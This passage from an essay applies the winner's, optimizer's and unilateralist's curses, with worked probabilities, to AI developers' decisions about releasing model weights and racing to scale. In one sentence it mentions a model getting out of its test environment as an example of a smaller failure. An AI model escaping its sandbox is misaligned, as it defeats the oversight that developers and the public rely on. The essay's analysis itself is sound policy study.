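All these experiments involved an uncertain value, whereas catastrophic risk is a probability, and that difference could matter. Ngangoué and Schotter (2022), in *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, had 107 students bid for lottery tickets in groups of four. Some students knew the chance of winning but not the size of the prize, and others knew the prize but not the chance. The two auctions are strategically equivalent. Yet students unsure of the prize tended to bid more than their own estimate justified, while those unsure of the probability tended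 to bid slightly less than the equilibrium bid. Eissa, Rosmer and Yap (2023), in *A Comment on The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle (2023)*, reproduced the result from the original data.

This is a reason to doubt that AI developers would behave like the students with the jars. However, the experimenters told the students the exact range for the unknown probability, which nobody can do for AI risk. The size of the prize is also uncertain in AI, and the students overbid when they were uncertain about the size of the prize.

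### The optimizer's curse and rational overoptimism

One person choosing between several options has a similar problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are equally good and the errors are independent, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, the same as the overshoot for three bidders. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their original figures, give an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart.

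Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If options of this kind are worth *m* on average, with variance *τ*², and the estimate *x* has error variance *σ*², the adjusted estimate is *m* + (*x* − *m*)*τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²). When the two variances are equal, this halves the option's apparent advantage over the average. The original choice may still have been right. The problem, as Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*, is the inflated forecast that comes with it.

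A developer could suffer from the winner's curse even without rivals. Suppose it runs a safety test on ten versions of a model, releases the version with the best score and gives that score to a regulator. The score is probably too good, and a retest would probably give a worse one. *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani et al., 2026) finds a similar fault in management research, where evaluations based on an estimated model often predict substantial improvements that don't exist.

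In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) explains optimism differently. In this model, people have different priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing the evidence, and each chooses the action they think most likely to succeed. They therefore tend to choose actions whose chances they overrate. For example, suppose two methods of making an AI safe each have a 50% chance of working. Half the engineers give method A a 70% chance and method B 30%, and the other half believe the reverse. The average estimate for each method is correct, but every engineer chooses the method they overrate by 20 percentage points.

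Oil companies have reason to bid below their estimates because a rival's low bid is evidence that the tract is poor. Van den Steen's engineers have no such reason to adjust, because they already know that others disagree and think the others started from the wrong assumptions. Learning about the winner's curse ought to make the most optimistic AI developer more cautious if developers differ mainly because they have seen different noisy evidence, but if they differ in their priors, that developer may accept the mathematics without changing its plans.

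More information might not fix this either. Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, finds that people with different priors overestimate the precision of their own estimates, and tend to do so more as they get more data. This weakens the argument that developers' confidence must be justified because they know their models best, but it doesn't show that their confidence is wrong.

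### What carries over to AI

The selection effect applies readily to AI development, since it requires only noisy estimates and a tendency for optimists to act. AI developers would find it harder to learn to correct for it, as bidders do. The laboratory subjects improved by losing money repeatedly and seeing the true value after each auction. Oil companies had to wait five to ten years for results, and Capen complained that by then the managers responsible had often moved or been promoted. After an irreversible AI catastrophe, nobody could try again with a better estimate.

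Developers learn from smaller failures, such as a model that gets out of its test environment. But the auction experiments suggest such lessons may not transfer well. Subjects who had learned to make money against two or three rivals lost money when they faced five or six. Dyer, Kagel and Levin also tested construction managers, who bid for contracts for a living, and found they did no better than students. The researchers thought the managers relied on rules of thumb from their trade that didn't help in an unfamiliar auction.

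An optimist's record can look excellent until a catastrophe happens. If each release of a new model carried a 5% risk, a developer that thought the risk negligible would still have a 60% chance of getting through ten releases safely, and could then point critics to its ten successes. By contrast, an oil company that was too optimistic about the Gulf could see its mistake from the many dry holes it drilled.

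The oil companies also paid for their own mistakes, and the government gained whatever they overpaid, but nobody would gain what was lost in an AI catastrophe.

An oil lease has one winner, but several developers can build similar models at once. A developer will go ahead if its estimate is above its break-even point, even if another developer's estimate is higher. If the true value of a project is exactly at that point, the developers that go ahead will have overestimated it by 0.80*σ* on average. Adding more developers doesn't change this average, but it does make it more likely that at least one will go ahead.

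## The unilateralist's curse: when one actor can decide for all

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how likely it is that at least one of several well-meaning actors will start a project that harms everyone.

### The model

Suppose *N* actors can each start a project whose true value to the world is *V*\*. Each wants to start it only if *V*\* is above zero. None knows *V*\*, so each estimates it as *V*\* + *d*, where *d* is an independent random error. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*.

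If the project is harmful, *V*\* is negative, and an actor wrongly approves of it only if its error is larger than −*V*\*. The actor therefore holds back with probability *F*(−*V*\*). All *N* actors hold back with probability *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ.

Suppose a project is worth −1 and the actors' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *F*(1) is 0.841, so a single actor goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time. Five actors all hold back with probability 0.841⁵, or 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. The table also gives results for partly shared errors.

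| Actors able to act | Chance that someone goes ahead, independent errors | Same chance, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% |

In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the chance approaches 100% as *N* grows, unless errors can never be large enough to make the project look good.

Excessive caution does much less damage. A single actor would miss 16% of projects worth +1, but five actors would all miss such a project only about once in 10,000 times. Having many actors therefore helps if most projects are good. But if half are worth +1 and half −1, a single actor gains 0.34 per project on average, while five independent actors gain 0.21.

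The actors in this model aren't selfish, and their estimates are right on average. Optimistic bias is a separate problem that makes the curse worse. If all five actors overestimate the project's value by 0.5 on average, the chance that someone goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%, while if they underestimate it by the same amount, the chance falls to 29%. A profession that attracts optimists would therefore suffer more from the curse.

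Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the reverse side of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Under the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The same five actors, voting by majority, would approve the project worth −1 only 3% of the time, because three of them would have to be wrong at once. They have the same information in both cases, but when each is free to act, the project goes ahead if just one of them is wrong.

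The curse is worse when nobody can undo the project, but it still applies when somebody can. People waste resources reversing bad projects, the damage may be done before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may keep undoing each other's work.

If any one actor can block a project, the most pessimistic actor decides rather than the most optimistic. Five actors who each hold a veto have a 58% chance of blocking a project worth +1. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members each have a veto. National interest explains some vetoes, but the United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks, which is a claim about the common good. If five well-meaning regulators could each veto an AI model, they would probably block too many good ones. A voluntary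 pause in AI development has the same structure, since any one developer can spoil it by continuing.

### Rabbits, the hydrogen bomb and the climate

Bostrom and colleagues' clearest example of a bad outcome is Australia's rabbit plague. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported some rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits, but one person doing so was enough to cause the plague.

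Rabbits had reached Australia long before Austin's shipment. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) point out that five domestic rabbits arrived in Sydney with the first British settlers in 1788. Settlers kept and moved rabbits for the next 70 years, but almost none of those populations spread far. Austin's 24 rabbits had wild ancestry. Of the 62 rabbits the researchers sampled across mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single genetic group, which they trace to Austin's shipment.

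Other people had released rabbits before Austin did, and nothing terrible had happened. That would have made his low estimate of the harm look reasonable, but the earlier rabbits were of a different kind. Austin is also a poor example of an altruist, because he released the rabbits to hunt them.

The hydrogen bomb case fits the assumption of good motives better. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Howard Morland pieced the mechanism together from public sources for *The Progressive*, a magazine whose staff thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by keeping nuclear policy from public scrutiny. They accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. A court temporarily blocked publication in March 1979, but the article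 came out that November. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

They also discuss the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He at first planned to tell nobody. After war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

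In their hypothetical geoengineering case, any of 20 advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the global temperature falls by almost one degree.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that a single city would begin such a project over the objections of the rest of the world. International negotiations force governments to share their estimates, which protects against the curse even though the negotiations weren't designed for that. Other institutions offer similar protection. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and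 puts future AI in all three categories.

### A trial run with GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because of concerns about misuse. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size model. One person who had trained a replica kept it private, explaining in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might be a shortcut to a more powerful model.

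Two master's students at Brown University then released their model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They gave public-spirited reasons for the release, arguing that an overwhelming number of people could train a similar model and that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

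As the model predicts, the weights came out even though several groups held back. But the feared harm didn't follow. When OpenAI released its own full-size version that November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The students' optimism seems to have been roughly right, so GPT-2 is a good example of one actor deciding for all, but not of a harmful project.

### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

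The model assumes that a project is worth the same whoever carries it out. That is roughly true of releasing a given set of weights, which work the same whoever uploads them, but different developers release different weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, finds significant disparities in safety practices between developers and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release. The outcome is worse than the formula implies if the developers most eager to release are also the least careful, and better if they are the most careful.

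The value of a release also depends on what people can already get elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this by assuming that each group finds a substitute for a withheld model at some rate *λ* per year. After *t* years, the group still lacks a substitute with probability e^(−*λt*), so that is the share of the model's usefulness that an immediate release would have added by then. With the paper's illustrative rates, the share after one year is 39% for sophisticated attackers, 50% for defenders, and nearly all for casual wrongdoers, who have almost no other source.

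This weakens the curse for developers who release later, because the first release has already done much of the harm and good. It also gives each of them a reason to go ahead, as it did for the Brown students. If every actor expects somebody else to release soon, one of them will, even if none would have otherwise.

The least realistic assumption is that the actors' errors are independent. Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, as they do the winner's curse. In the table, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead from 58% to 41%, and makes each additional actor matter less.

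The actors also differ greatly in what they can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes model weights as prohibitively expensive for most actors to develop. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it in July 2026. At any given time, only a few developers can release a model at the frontier. If only one can, *N* is 1 and the curse does not arise, though that developer can still make a mistake.

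However, *N* doesn't stay small for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the leading developers all keep their weights private, they may delay open-weight models with similar abilities by only a few months.

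The actors who acquire the ability to act are also not a random sample. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people lack the means to undertake a project only because they judged it a bad idea long ago. This matters a great deal for AI, where the means take years and billions of dollars to acquire. The actors who do acquire them will tend to be optimists even if people as a whole are unbiased, and the example of five actors with an average bias of 0.5 shows how much that could add to the risk.

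Developers also have more than two options when deciding whether to build or release a model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives vetted organizations early use of its hacking models without handing over the weights, as The Next Web explains. These intermediate options lower the risk because an unsure developer can choose a less drastic one.

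But the chance of release grows over time, because a developer that withholds a model today can release it next year, while one that publishes the weights can't take them back. If five actors each formed a completely fresh estimate once a year, the chance that at least one would release the model worth −1 within five years would be about 99%. Real estimates carry over from year to year, so the true figure would be lower, but repeated decisions would still make release more likely.

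The assumption of common aims is partly right. After Kimi K3 nearly matched American frontier models, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 20 other signatories, urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI also signed and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argues that openness helps defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that broad access seems at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. In biology, he worries that attackers could quickly turn viruses into weapons while defenses would take years. This could easily be a sincere disagreement about whether *V*\* is positive or negative.

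But each side's opinion also suits its business. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue, while open release can spread a company's technology and undercut a competitor's product, even as misuse harms third parties. Amodei mainly fears authoritarian governments that want AI for military superiority and repression, which isn't a common aim.

Private motives raise the risk even if they cancel out on average. Suppose each of the five actors adds a private gain or loss to its estimate, drawn independently with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the figures they act on rises from 1 to 1.41, and the chance that someone releases the model worth −1 rises from 58% to 75%. The actors with private reasons to hold back can't offset the ones with private reasons to release, because one release is enough.

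### Releasing weights and scaling up

Releasing a model's weights fits the unilateralist's curse well. Anyone who has the weights can publish them quickly and cheaply, no rival can undo it, and a government can stop only the developers within its reach. As Commey points out, American chip controls can slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. The main practical limit is that someone who downloads a model may not have the hardware to run it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after announcing the model, but it recommends running it on at least 64 AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models.

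Scaling, or training ever larger models over several years, fits the unilateralist's curse less well. An optimistic developer can't do it alone, since it needs investors, chips, electricity and staff for the whole period, and any of these could run out. Each new model provides evidence about the next, so the developer can correct an overly optimistic estimate if warnings come before the catastrophe and it heeds them. Who builds a model also matters more, because the company that trains it and keeps the weights controls its safeguards. Some founders entered the field for that reason. One developer's decision to scale usually changes when a capability arrives rather than whether it does, so the size of the curse depends on whether the most optimistic developer sets the pace.

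A developer that scales up but never publishes its weights can still increase the number of others able to release a similar model. Amodei says that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

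## What a careful actor should do on finding itself the most optimistic

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for an actor who is about to do something on everyone's behalf and notices that nobody else in the same position has done it. Under this principle, an actor who could start or block a project alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. An unusually pessimistic regulator should likewise hesitate to veto a project.

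"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes three ways to comply with its principle. The actors can pool their information, each can adjust its own estimate to allow for the others' disagreement, or each can keep its estimate but let the group decide what to do.

### Pooling information

Pooling estimates works best when it is possible. If the five actors from the earlier example average theirs, the typical error falls from 1 to 0.45, and the chance that they approve the project worth −1 falls from 58% to about 1%.

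Sometimes consulting others can spread dangerous information. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, scientists have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV, and they can't consult widely about whether to publish without revealing the discovery. AI developers have a milder version of this problem, since the evidence that a model is safe may include details they want to hide from competitors.

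Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that honest, rational people with the same prior can't "agree to disagree", as Aaronson puts it in *The Complexity of Agreement*. If their opinions are common knowledge, the opinions must be equal. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the opinions, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

An example adapted from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows how this works. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4, and Alice and Bob want the probability that it is 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is below 3, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. The number is 1. Alice knows it is 1 or 2, so she says one half. Bob knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so he says one third, which tells everyone that the number isn't 4. Alice then repeats her answer. If the number were 3, she would now know it and say zero, so Bob rules out 3 and also says one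 half.

Neither of them revealed what they had seen. Another person's different opinion is itself valuable information, as the textbook *Game Theory* (2015) points out. The conversation can also be short. Aaronson proves that two such people can very probably agree to within a margin *ε* after exchanging on the order of 1/*ε*² bits, or about 100 bits for a margin of 0.1.

The theorem doesn't apply to people with different priors, such as the engineers in Van den Steen's model, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that this limits its use. But an optimist can't always defend a disagreement by appealing to a different prior. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) shows that rational people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. By this reasoning, a founder who concedes that their optimistic prior came from friends and temperament, rather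 than from anything about AI, has no good reason to keep it.

Real people seem much more stubborn than Alice and Bob. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even with incentives to share their best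 arguments.

The participants were forecasters and outside experts, and none of them had to decide on a release. Still, the results suggest that a lot of disagreement about AI would remain even if developers shared everything they knew with each other.

### Conditioning on being decisive

Even an actor that can't talk to the others can learn from their inaction. Its choice matters only if nobody else acts, because otherwise the project happens anyway. It should therefore judge the project as if all the others had rejected it, much as a careful bidder in an auction bids below their own estimate of the item's value.

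Bostrom and colleagues work out an example in which the true values of projects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each actor's estimate adds independent noise with the same distribution. Each actor goes ahead only if its estimate exceeds a threshold *T*. With *N* actors, the probability that at least one goes ahead with a project worth *V* is 1 − *F*(*T* − *V*)ᴺ, where *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the noise. The best threshold maximizes the average of *V* times that probability over all projects. It is 0 for one actor, 0.54 for two, about 1 for four and about 1.13 for five.

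When there are two actors, one with an estimate of 0.54 should first halve it to 0.27, because the noise varies as much as the true values do. Assuming that the other actor's estimate was also below 0.54 lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero. Going ahead is therefore worthwhile only if the estimate is above 0.54.

Few people reason this way unaided. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, describe an experiment with a jar of seven red balls and three blue ones. The experimenter draws a ball, and the subject, who can't see it, votes on its color along with two computers. The subject wins if the majority is right. One computer always votes red and the other always votes for the true color. The subject's vote matters only if the ball is blue, so the subject should always vote blue. Only about 15% of subjects did, compared with 54% when the instructions stressed that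 their vote would count only if the computers disagreed.

In a similar experiment, about three-quarters of subjects voted correctly after seeing that the computers had disagreed. When the same people voted again without seeing the other votes, only 20% did so. A developer would probably learn more from a rival's announced decision not to release a model than from imagining such a decision.

Someone could object that a rational developer would make this correction automatically, so the curse affects only actors who take their own estimates at face value. This is partly right. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues give the example of actors who each see a red or green light, where green means "go ahead" and the light is right 75% of the time. Suppose there are five actors and that good and bad projects are equally common. If everyone else acts on a green light, an actor who sees green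 changes the outcome only if the other four saw red. In that case the chance that the project is good is 1 in 28, so the actor should do nothing. But if everyone reasons like that, nobody ever acts, so the others' inaction is no evidence of what they saw, and an actor who sees green should trust it after all.

Rational actors can avoid the worst of the curse if each goes ahead on a green light only some of the time, which works out at 43% for five actors. A bad project then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 76% if everyone acts on every green light, but the group misses 14% of good projects instead of 0.1%. As more actors are added, the chance of a bad project going ahead levels off at about 42% instead of approaching certainty. The five would still do much better by coordinating, since a majority vote would be wrong only 10% of the time, whether the project was good or bad.

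### Letting the group decide

The third way to comply doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They illustrate it with the deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person able to start a project may decide whether to start it. The table compares this rule with the alternatives for five actors, using the same distributions of values and errors as the threshold example. An actor that always knew the true value would gain 0.40 per project.

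| How the five decide | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead | Average gain per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | almost 100% | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% | 0.28 |
| Each acts only above 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.35 |
| They pool their estimates | 1% | 99% | 0.36 |

Letting the tallest actor decide works because height has nothing to do with optimism. The tallest actor is wrong as often as anyone, but its errors average out to zero, while those of the actor keenest to proceed do not. Bostrom and colleagues say this rule nearly matches the Bayesian threshold. That is fair for harmful projects, where the rule prevents most of the mistakes. Across all projects, it captures only a little over half of the improvement, because it ignores what the other four actors know.

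Nobody would accept the rule in practice, so they suggest three more plausible ones. Actors can defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming. Deferring to national law is a weak safeguard for AI because the country with the most optimistic government will permit what the others forbid.

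Who gets to vote also matters, and a vote among frontier developers would have two problems. First, it would be biased toward approval. If the five actors able to build something are all optimists who overestimate its value by 0.5 on average, each has a 31% chance of approving the project worth −1, and a majority approves it 17% of the time, compared with 3% for unbiased voters. Second, the vote would exclude the pessimists who never acquired the ability to build it, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that there is a moral case for including everyone the project would affect.

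### Does the argument hold?

The case for conformity has four premises:

1. Several actors could each carry out the project alone.
2. They all want roughly the same thing.
3. The others held back because they judged the project harmful, on evidence the optimist doesn't have.
4. Nothing else already discourages people from acting alone as much as it should.

If all four are true, a favorable estimate isn't enough to justify acting alone. The first is true for publishing the weights of a model that several developers could match, but less so for scaling.

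The premise that everyone wants the same thing is false more often than it seems. Bostrom and colleagues' working paper gives the example of a criminal cartel that any one boss could destroy by withdrawing, where society is better off if the bosses don't conform. Frontier developers aren't a cartel in that sense, but if the others held back a product because it would lower their prices, a more optimistic company would have no reason to defer to them.

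History is the main evidence against the premise that people act alone too readily. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that the principle of conformity would have done good if everyone had followed it in the past. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* (Hornbein, 2020) argues that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the downsides in most areas. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to get doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Hornbein adds that people already face pressure to conform from friends, employers and the law, so another principle of conformity would mostly slow down progress.

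This is persuasive as a general point about life, but the examples don't help an optimistic AI developer much. Schindler and Tubman defied people whose aims they rejected. Hospitals could try handwashing and stop if it didn't work. Petrov chose to avoid setting off something irreversible. Bostrom and colleagues add that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones.

They also consider whether centuries of scientific defiance were one large gamble on innovation that succeeded by luck. If so, the record is no reason to reject the principle now. But if defiance did good because people were otherwise too deferential, and they still are, following the principle could make things worse. Freitas-Groff, in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, also worries that people may already conform about the right amount by instinct. That seems unlikely for companies racing to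 be first, where the founders' reputations and fortunes depend on doing what others haven't.

Hornbein makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but says that people in those areas already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals are a minor factor. Neither claim is clearly true of AI, where developers disagree about how dangerous open weights are and many give public-spirited reasons for their position.

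Armstrong has a different reason for thinking the principle is often unnecessary. He thinks institutions already put individual errors to good use. Entrepreneurs should take the curse as a warning that they will probably fail, but society still benefits from those who ignore it. He makes exceptions for rare disasters, weak regulation and new technology. Rare disasters leave little data, so people rely on models and their estimates vary more, which strengthens the curse. He also thinks large technology companies need to be more careful than small ones, because they can reach huge numbers of people before a regulator can react.

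### Whistleblowers and dissenters

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so an imaginary vote among those people would have gone against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that he could have imagined a vote that included outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know.

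This reply is a bit too convenient, because anyone can find a group that agrees with them. It works better with a fixed rule, such as counting everyone who would bear the consequences and imagining that they knew the facts. An AI company employee with proof that managers had hidden a danger would then have a good case for disclosing it. Colleagues who stayed silent may have been protecting their jobs, and the disclosure helps everyone else correct their estimates. An employee who wanted to leak a model's weights would have a much weaker case, because the people it would endanger might well vote against it.

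Arguing against the majority is easier to defend than acting against it. A commenter on Hornbein's essay recommends "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". The working paper says the principle could be seen to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing. But Galileo was publishing a theory that others were free to reject, not making a decision for them. Suppressing arguments would also weaken the principle, because agreement is good evidence only if people reached it independently.

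### What rivals' restraint tells a developer

Suppose a developer has a favorable estimate of what releasing a model would do for the world, and four rivals could have released a similar model but didn't. If the developer knows that all four had equally good evidence, wanted the same thing and would have released on any positive estimate, it can infer that all four estimates were negative. With the distributions in the threshold example, the developer would need an estimate of about 3.3 to justify release, and it would get one that high for only about one project in 100. If the rivals had better evidence, it would need an even higher estimate.

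A developer that finds itself the most optimistic should hold back unless it has specific evidence that its rivals lacked. If it has such evidence, it can show them and see whether they change their minds.

The required estimate is much lower if the rivals held back for other reasons. If they were already being careful and would have released only if their estimates were above 1.13, 1.13 is enough for this developer too. If they never considered a release, or held back purely to protect their revenue, their restraint is not evidence about the danger, and any positive estimate is enough.

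Most developers won't know which of these is true. Suppose the developer initially thinks it equally likely that all four rivals rejected the release on a negative estimate and that none of them considered it. It then needs an estimate of only about 0.2 to go ahead. Even if it starts out 90% sure that they rejected the release, it needs only about 0.8. Four separate rejections would be unlikely if the release were as good as it looks, so a developer that favors it will tend to conclude that the others never considered it.

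The argument is valid but dangerous for anyone inclined to motivated reasoning, because a small doubt about the rivals' motives removes most of the warning. The developer can often settle that doubt by asking the rivals, and should do so before publishing weights that it can't take back.

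## Whether the most optimistic developer sets the pace

AI development could be fast because one developer sees little danger and pushes ahead. It could also be fast because worried developers keep going, since a developer that stopped alone would lose its position without making the world much safer. Convincing the optimist of the danger would slow development in the first case and might change nothing in the second.

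### Removing the optimist

Suppose three developers are deciding whether to build a new generation of models. They put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 30%, and the chance is the same whether one of them builds or all three do. Assume that each cares only about the value of its own business, which is 100 if nobody builds and 0 after a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the businesses of developers that build together are worth 95 each, because they have spent a lot and gained nothing on each other. The table varies two other invented numbers.

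| Value of building alone | Value of holding back while others build | Who builds | Who builds without the 2% developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 100 | Only the 2% developer | Nobody |
| 105 | 50 | All three | Both or neither |
| 150 | 50 | All three | Both |

In the first row, building alone is worthwhile only for a developer who estimates the risk at below 4.8%, and nobody loses much by staying out. The developer who estimates it at 2% decides for everyone, as in the one-act model of the unilateralist's curse.

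In the second row, a developer that gets left behind loses half its value. Once the 2% developer builds, the others face the danger whatever they do. The 30% developer expects 0.7 × 95 = 66.5 from joining in and 0.7 × 50 = 35 from staying out, so it builds too. Without the 2% developer, the other two would do best if both held back, but each would still build if it expected the other to. The 10% developer should hold back only if it is at least 88% sure that the other will, while the 30% developer needs to be only 54% sure.

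In the third row, being the only builder is so valuable that building is worth trying at any risk below 33%, and removing the optimist makes no difference.

### What the race models assume about beliefs

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) was the first formal model of an AI race. Each team chooses how careful to be. Being more careful slows a team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. More teams make the race more dangerous. Knowing more about a rival's progress does too, because teams that are nearly level have the most to gain from cutting corners. In the model, all the teams agree on how much danger a given shortcut adds.

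*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies similar reasoning to two states that share the 15% risk estimate. Depending on the stakes, both pause, both race, or trust between them determines which of the two they do. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing, hoping to overtake. The laggard then behaves like an optimist even though it agrees with the leader about the danger.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two competing companies would stop AI development for good. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company has got, and both companies know how large it is. A company has reason to continue while the percentage increase in its profits from a little more progress exceeds the added chance of disaster. If each could see immediately when the other stopped, the first to stop could count on the other to follow, so both would stop by the point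 where continuing was no longer worthwhile even if the rival stood still.

That reassurance disappears if news of a stop travels slowly, or if a company suspects that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study the second problem in a case where both companies would happily stop at once if the other did. They find three zones of trust:

- With low trust, the companies always race until disaster.
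- With intermediate trust, they might stop immediately or race until disaster.
- With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection can make things worse in the middle zone at first, because it tempts each company to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the same economists model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances steadily. Disaster can happen only while the leading model is ahead of safety research, and the hazard is the rate at which it would then strike. If the hazard is low, the companies race. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, and if it is high, only pacing is. Suppose equal progress at top speed would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, and safety research moves at half that speed. Pacing at the speed of safety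 research then lowers their profit growth by 5 points a year, so pacing together is better for them only if the hazard from racing is above 5% a year. Secrecy makes pacing harder, since a company that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

Gan's three-developer model, which also assumes agreement about the danger, estimates how much of the speed comes from competition. Developers acting jointly would accept a month's delay if it reduced the total hazard by at least 0.25 points. A developer that counts only its own third of the danger requires 0.75 points, and one that also competes for a prize requires 8.3. The competing developers therefore race through the transition in 18 months instead of 69. A common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%, or to 4.1% if everyone also spends a quarter of their computing power on safety.

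A developer that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one developer slows to the speed the rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on improving their models only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule would bring.

However, Gan doesn't observe how fiercely developers compete. Gan assumes that they accept the 75% figure and spend half their computing power on research, and then calculates how strong the competition must be. If they think the risk is 25%, the 8.3 points fall to 1.7, and much weaker competition explains the same speed. If they think it is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses are enough to explain the speed without any competition for a prize.

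### Adding an optimist to the models

None of these models includes developers who disagree about the hazard. The changes below are illustrations, not results from the papers.

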